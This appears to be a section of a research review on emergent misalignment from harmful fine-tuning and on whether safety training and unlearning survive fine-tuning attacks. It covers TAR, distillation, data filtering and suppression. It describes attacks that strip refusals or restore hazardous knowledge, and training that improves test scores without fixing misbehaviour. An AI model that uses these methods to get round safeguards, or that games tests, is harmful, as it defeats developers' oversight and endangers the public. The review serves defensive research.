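If a model already has a bad character it can use, becoming bad in general may be easier than becoming bad in one subject. It only has to use that character more often, whereas giving bad advice about medicine alone also requires learning when not to use it. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Anna Soligo and colleagues that found broad misalignment easier to induce than misalignment limited to one task.

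Li and colleagues doubt that harmful fine-tuning simply switches on an evil character. In 12 combinations of model and harmful dataset, they measured how far each test prompt's activations in the original model were from the training prompts' average. After fine-tuning, the models generally gave less harmful answers to prompts that were further away, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. When the researchers instead told a model to act as an evil character, distance made no difference to how harmful its answers were.

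That correlation is somewhat exaggerated, because they averaged up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the layer where it was strongest. In a more direct test of format, they found that rewriting bad advice as code, or insecure code as advice, reduced misalignment by about half on average, even though the content stayed the same. A single switch that worked equally well for every prompt would not produce these patterns.

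They also found that misalignment doesn't always have the same direction. In one model, the directions produced by medical and financial training had a similarity of 0.77, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The medical and insecure-code directions had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made that model more misaligned.

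These findings conflict less with Nadaf's than they first appear to. The misaligned models that Nadaf compared had all learned from bad advice, the format for which Li and colleagues also found similar directions. Nadaf did find the shared subspace in code, but by prompting an undamaged model, not by training it on insecure code. A model could have a stored bad character that different kinds of training bring out in different ways and to different degrees. This is a weaker claim than saying that misalignment has a single switch, but if it is true, broad damage would still be easy to cause.

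### Predictions about easy repair

The theorem about reachable states shows only that when steering restores a behaviour, the model's states won't exactly match those a prompt would produce. It doesn't predict when fine-tuning will repair a model easily. The other two explanations do, and their predictions agree in some cases and differ in others.

| Attempted repair or relearning | If steep directions explain it | If stored alternatives explain it | Result so far |
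|---|---|---|---|
| Restore refusals after harmful fine-tuning | Easy with a few refusals | Easy with a few refusals | One example was enough in several models |
| Bring back unlearned facts by training on other facts | Easy only if both sets depend on the same steep directions | Easy if the facts are still in the weights | About 90% of the loss recovered after RMU |
| Teach refusal to a model that has never had safety training | Easy if the loss on refusals is steep | Harder, unless pretraining already taught it to refuse | Not tested with a single refusal |
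| Combine two skills that the model has only used separately | No clear prediction | Hard, because the combination isn't stored | Median accuracy of 4% to 52% after eight examples |

Both explanations predict success in the first case, so it can't distinguish them. The recovery of facts missing from the retraining data favours stored alternatives, because a steep direction can speed up learning but can't supply a missing fact. Huang and colleagues found that models with similar scores relearned a behaviour at different speeds depending on how long they had previously trained on it, which also favours stored alternatives. But those models may have differed in steepness too, so a better test would compare models with similar steepness and different training histories.

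Behaviour can be hard to restore even when the network still stores what it needs. In Liu's study, the model made overthinking errors on questions it usually got right. Steering couldn't reliably fix these errors, probably because each one needed a different change.

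## Whether the asymmetry limits repair as a safety method

Safety added after training is not always easier to undo than to add. FRP removed knowledge from a small Llama model without any training, and brief fine-tuning brought little of it back, though the removal also made the model less useful. In several models, a single refusal example restored lost safety training, which is as few examples as any attack could use.

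The ratio of repair cost to attack cost is also a poor measure of safety. A defence that costs a developer a million dollars to add and an attacker a hundred thousand to undo is useful if few attackers have that much to spend, while one that costs a dollar to add and ten dollars to undo stops almost nobody. The cost of breaking a defence matters mainly relative to the attacker's budget, and only if the attacker can act last.

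### Whoever changes the weights last

A developer who makes the last change to a model can repair a broken behaviour, however easy it was to break, as long as they notice the damage and have the resources to fix it. But if an attacker with the resources to break the behaviour makes the last change, the model ends up broken, however easy it would be to repair. Easy repair therefore helps only those who keep control of the weights.

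A developer that keeps its weights private can repair and test the model repeatedly. Later training may weaken the model's refusals, but training on a few safety examples can often restore them before release. Unless somebody steals the weights, it hardly matters that an outsider could have broken the model easily. An incomplete repair that appears complete is a greater danger.

Some developers let customers fine-tune a model without giving them its weights. The developer runs the training and serves the result, so it can inspect the data, limit the training and repair the model before anyone uses it. Bach and colleagues tested one such precaution, selecting training examples by the size of their gradients, as Qwen3-4B learned four harmless tasks in turn. Attacks succeeded 16.6% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 11.8% after training on a random fifth of the examples, but only 6.0%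 when the examples chosen had medium-sized gradients. Choosing those with the smallest gradients lowered the rate to 3.0%, but also lowered task scores by about two points.

Customers may also intend harm. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested defences against a restricted attack of at most 64 training steps with 2% harmful data. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. After they tuned one defence, Booster, against this attack, it lowered Qwen3-8B's post-attack score from 0.56 to 0.07. Under an unrestricted attack, the score was 0.82 or higher with every version of the defences tested. A defence that is useless for public weights may therefore still be useful where the developer limits the training.

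Acting last doesn't help a developer who doesn't know what to repair. Customers can disguise harmful training data as harmless, and a model that passes the usual tests may still misbehave on prompts resembling the data that damaged it.

A developer who releases a model's weights has to build in any defences beforehand, and anyone can attack the model afterwards. Hossain and colleagues ran nine kinds of attack on 21 models with public weights, trying up to 40 settings for each and keeping only results where the model lost no more than a tenth of its exam score. Every model's worst score under these attacks was above 0.74, including five models with added defences. Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.93 in a smaller test. These defences all relied on refusal, so the results don't cover models that lack the dangerous knowledge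 in the first place.

### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make unlearning last by simulating the attacker during training. Their method, TAR, starts from a model that has already unlearned the hazardous material. It repeatedly fine-tunes a temporary copy on that material for 64 steps, then adjusts the original so that a copy attacked in this way would do worse. The original model's weights minimise

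*λ*₁ × average loss of the attacked copies + *λ*₂ × loss on material to keep.

The first loss is low when an attacked copy's predictions on hazardous text remain uncertain. The second is low when the model still predicts ordinary text well and its activations on that text stay near their starting values. The two constants set the balance between these losses.

When Tamirisa and colleagues used a first loss that rewarded high prediction error in the attacked copies, the error rose sharply for the first few steps and then fell, so the attacker soon recovered. Rewarding uncertainty instead kept the simulated attacker from succeeding at any point.

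Across 26 fine-tuning attacks, usually of 500 steps, accuracy on WMDP's biology questions after the attack averaged 35.2% for TAR, compared with 64.9% for RMU and 70.5% for the undefended model. But TAR also lowered accuracy on unrelated exam questions from 67.3% to 54.7%. A version of TAR for refusals helped much less, with an attack success rate of 63.9% after fine-tuning, compared with 72.5% for ordinary refusal training.

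Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found that TAR was much weaker than this average suggested. They reran three of the original attacks five times each on a released TAR model, changing only the random seed. The best run of each attack brought accuracy above 60%. An attacker with a copy of the weights can keep the best of many attempts. For example, if each attempt has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

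They also investigated why some attacks had failed. The model produced extremely large gradients at the start of fine-tuning, which seem to have made the attacker's training fail, and a more stable training setup largely avoided the problem. Tamirisa and colleagues had chosen their loss to prevent a similar weakness.

The side effects were also worse than the original tests had shown. The model's score on school maths problems fell from 74.4% to 4.8%, and it often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" In Hossain and colleagues' later tests, TAR lowered the average score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 in one Llama model and made no difference in two others. None of the other six defences they reimplemented withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful.

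### Copying the behaviour into a new network

After unlearning, a model's weights may still contain the knowledge even when its outputs don't show it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested this with small models. They trained one model on English and Korean and, as the ideal comparison, another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's output probabilities on both languages until the two behaved almost identically.

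Researchers trained a model that knew English and Korean to copy the outputs of an English-only model. When they then fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The researchers saw the same pattern when the knowledge to remove was multiplication and division. Two networks can therefore behave almost identically while one is much easier to break, so testing outputs alone cannot establish that a repair will last.

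This kind of copying is called distillation. In practice a developer has no ideal model to copy, so Lee and colleagues first unlearned the unwanted ability by standard methods, then distilled the result into a new network. The copy resisted relearning much better than the unlearned model did, and in some cases nearly as well as a model that had never learned the material. This is likely because the new network learns only from the old one's outputs, which hidden knowledge mostly doesn't affect.

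Training a new network is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned one and letting distillation repair it. The damaged weights are

(1 − *α*) × unlearned weights + *α* × *β* × random noise,

where *β* sets the strength of the noise. With *α* at 0, the network is unchanged, and with both at 1 it starts from scratch. More damage made the final model harder to break but took longer to repair. At the strongest setting, the method matched the resistance of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60% to 80% of the compute.

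The results were weaker on a real model, Gemma-2-2B. Distillation made unlearned WMDP knowledge harder to recover but lowered the model's MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect the cause was too little training, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much data as the model's original corpus. That is plausible, but nobody has shown that more training would solve the problem in a large model.

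### Leaving knowledge out from the start

Developers can also filter the training data, so that the model never learns the material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens after removing documents about hazardous biology. They used a list of keywords to flag suspect documents, and in one version they then checked some of those documents with a classifier. The filtering used less than 1% of the training compute and didn't measurably harm the models' general ability.

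The filtered models still had little of this knowledge after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text. Earlier defences had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge at all, though it quickly undid a post-training defence called circuit breaking.

O'Brien and colleagues ask whether filtering the training data is enough. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and someone who can run 100 training steps can probably run thousands. They think good data may be harder to obtain, since WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make. If so, filtering would protect best where the removed material is scarce.

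Filtering also can't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models did well on hazardous questions when given a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and such passages together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, likewise warns that search tools can supply abilities a developer kept out of training. However, someone who can already find the passage may gain little from having a model read it.

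### Finer filters and active suppression

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. An unfiltered model could match the performance of their largest filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered ones did. This eases the worry that a model must understand a subject to refuse it well.

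A model can perform poorly on a subject and still be easy to train on it. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents out of the ordinary training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting them. Gradient ascent often badly damages a fully trained model, but here ordinary training continued between the ascent steps and could repair much of the unintended damage.

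The table shows how many million tokens of medical research text each model needed before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
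| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, suppression meant the attack needed about 20 times as many training tokens as it did with document filtering alone, and performance on general text barely dropped. Token filtering only about doubled the number of tokens needed, despite its very large effect on what Rathi and Radford's models knew. The 2.09 million tokens needed to undo suppression are still only about 0.01% of the model's training data. Glarou and Jaggi's defence therefore took far more data to add than to undo, even though it was the hardest of the four defences to undo.

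These figures are far smaller than the 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood, but the tests differ. A model can get better at predicting medical text by learning its style and common vocabulary, whereas O'Brien and colleagues asked specialist questions. On medical questions, the suppressed models scored below the document-filtered ones throughout even the longest attacks, though by the end the token-filtered models did about equally well.

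Filtering a model's training data can leave much of a harmful ability intact. In October 2026, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the Chinese company Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, but its predecessor had scored only 33%, so it kept about five sixths of the improvement. Hacking probably depends heavily on general programming skill, which a developer can't filter out of a model meant to write software.

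Filtering training data seems less effective at limiting a model's willingness to behave harmfully than at limiting its knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data with toxic and harmful text filtered out. These models didn't consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small number of documents, while a model needs no particular facts to be rude or to attempt a harmful request. This hypothesis fits how few fine-tuning examples it takes to remove refusals.

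### What anyone can guarantee

The evidence for these defences comes from experiments, and a failed attack doesn't rule out a better one. A guarantee would have to cover every attack within stated limits. Those limits must include the attacker's resources, because no safeguard in the weights can stop someone with the resources to train an equally capable model from scratch. Tamirisa and colleagues explicitly exclude such attackers. Qi and colleagues compare such limits to the ratings for safes, one of which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

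A simple bound illustrates what a guarantee for fine-tuning would need. (The bound is original to this reference.) In plain gradient descent, each step moves the weights by the learning rate *η* times the length of the gradient. Suppose that length never exceeds *G*, and that every version of the network with the harmful behaviour lies at least a distance *R* from the released one. The number of steps needed to reach the behaviour is then at least

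*R* / (*η* × *G*).

With *R* = 10, *G* = 1 and *η* = 0.001, an attack needs at least 10,000 steps. Raising *η* to 0.01 lowers the minimum to 1,000. Someone who has the weights can choose *η*, so the bound offers little protection against them. But a developer that runs the fine-tuning for its customers can fix *η*, cap the gradients and limit the steps. The bound would then hold whatever data a customer supplied.

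Nobody knows *R* for a real model, since finding it would mean checking every network within that distance. Research on safety basins suggests that *R* may be small, because a short move in the worst direction can stop a model from refusing even when long random moves don't.

Chen and colleagues give a different argument for why some unlearning lasts. In a linear layer, the gradient for a weight is proportional to the activation that the weight multiplies. If that activation is zero on all the fine-tuning data, the gradient is zero and the weight doesn't change, so an edit confined to such weights would survive fine-tuning.

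This argument holds exactly only while the activations stay at zero, and training other layers can change them. In practice, nearly every weight has some use on both the forgotten and the retained material. The argument is also weaker if the attacker has the forgotten material, since that text activates the weights. FRP should therefore lose some of its advantage over RMU against such an attacker, but in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model it didn't. FRP's extraction strength rose about 8% as much as RMU's, whether fine-tuning used only retained data or both retained and forgotten data. Something else must contribute to the advantage, perhaps general damage to the model, since this version of FRP had much lower utility than RMU.

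### Repairs that fix the test but not the model

A developer with full control of the weights still needs to know whether a repair worked. The first released version of TAR scored close to chance on hazardous biology questions in the standard format. Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's usual chat format, without any fine-tuning, and found accuracy above 45% when they read its full answers. The model still had the knowledge, and the developers' test had failed to detect it.

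Alignment training can fail in the same way. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) experimented on older versions of Anthropic's model Claude. Training directly on cases like those in a test of misbehaviour improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked better, even though the dilemmas weren't about the model's own conduct, and cut misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude and on stories about AIs behaving well also helped.

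One explanation is that examples resembling the test teach a model what to do in that kind of situation, while advice and principles also teach reasons that apply elsewhere. This is hard to confirm from the outcomes alone, because the two kinds of training data differ in many other ways. Whether or not it is right, developers should judge a repair by tests that don't resemble the training data, and should expect the choice of data to affect the result.

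Anthropic hasn't solved this problem. In December, seven months after the more encouraging experiments, Jack Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. For a company that keeps its weights private, poor generalization seems a more serious limit than how easily an outsider could break the model.

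### A fundamental limit or a limit of present methods

Some of the difficulty looks fundamental. Once the weights are public, the developer can't stop anyone from training them further. An attacker needs little data to remove refusals, because the training doesn't have to add new knowledge. A defence would have to block that small change while still allowing the many harmless ones that users want. Hossain and colleagues found no resistant model among 21, as one would expect if such a defence were nearly impossible, though this doesn't prove that it is.

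For knowledge, the evidence points more towards a limit of present methods. Lee and colleagues' copied models behaved almost identically but differed greatly in how fast they relearned, so a trained network doesn't have to be easy to break. TAR failed partly because of defects that a better method might avoid, such as unstable gradients. Filtering raised the amount of fine-tuning a model could withstand from hundreds of steps to 10,000. None of this required a new kind of network. However, the most durable of these methods act before or during pretraining, or retrain much of the network, so they repair a finished model only in a loose sense.

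Larger models could make removed knowledge easier or harder to restore. More capable models learn new subjects from less data, which should make missing knowledge easier to add. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the training needed to undo document filtering did fall slightly with model size, from 0.13 to 0.10 million tokens, but the training needed to undo suppression rose about fivefold. Their largest model is tiny by current standards. If the training needed to undo suppression kept rising in models a hundred times larger, it would be hard to maintain that removed knowledge must always be easy to restore. That claim would look much stronger if larger models needed less training to undo every removal method tested.
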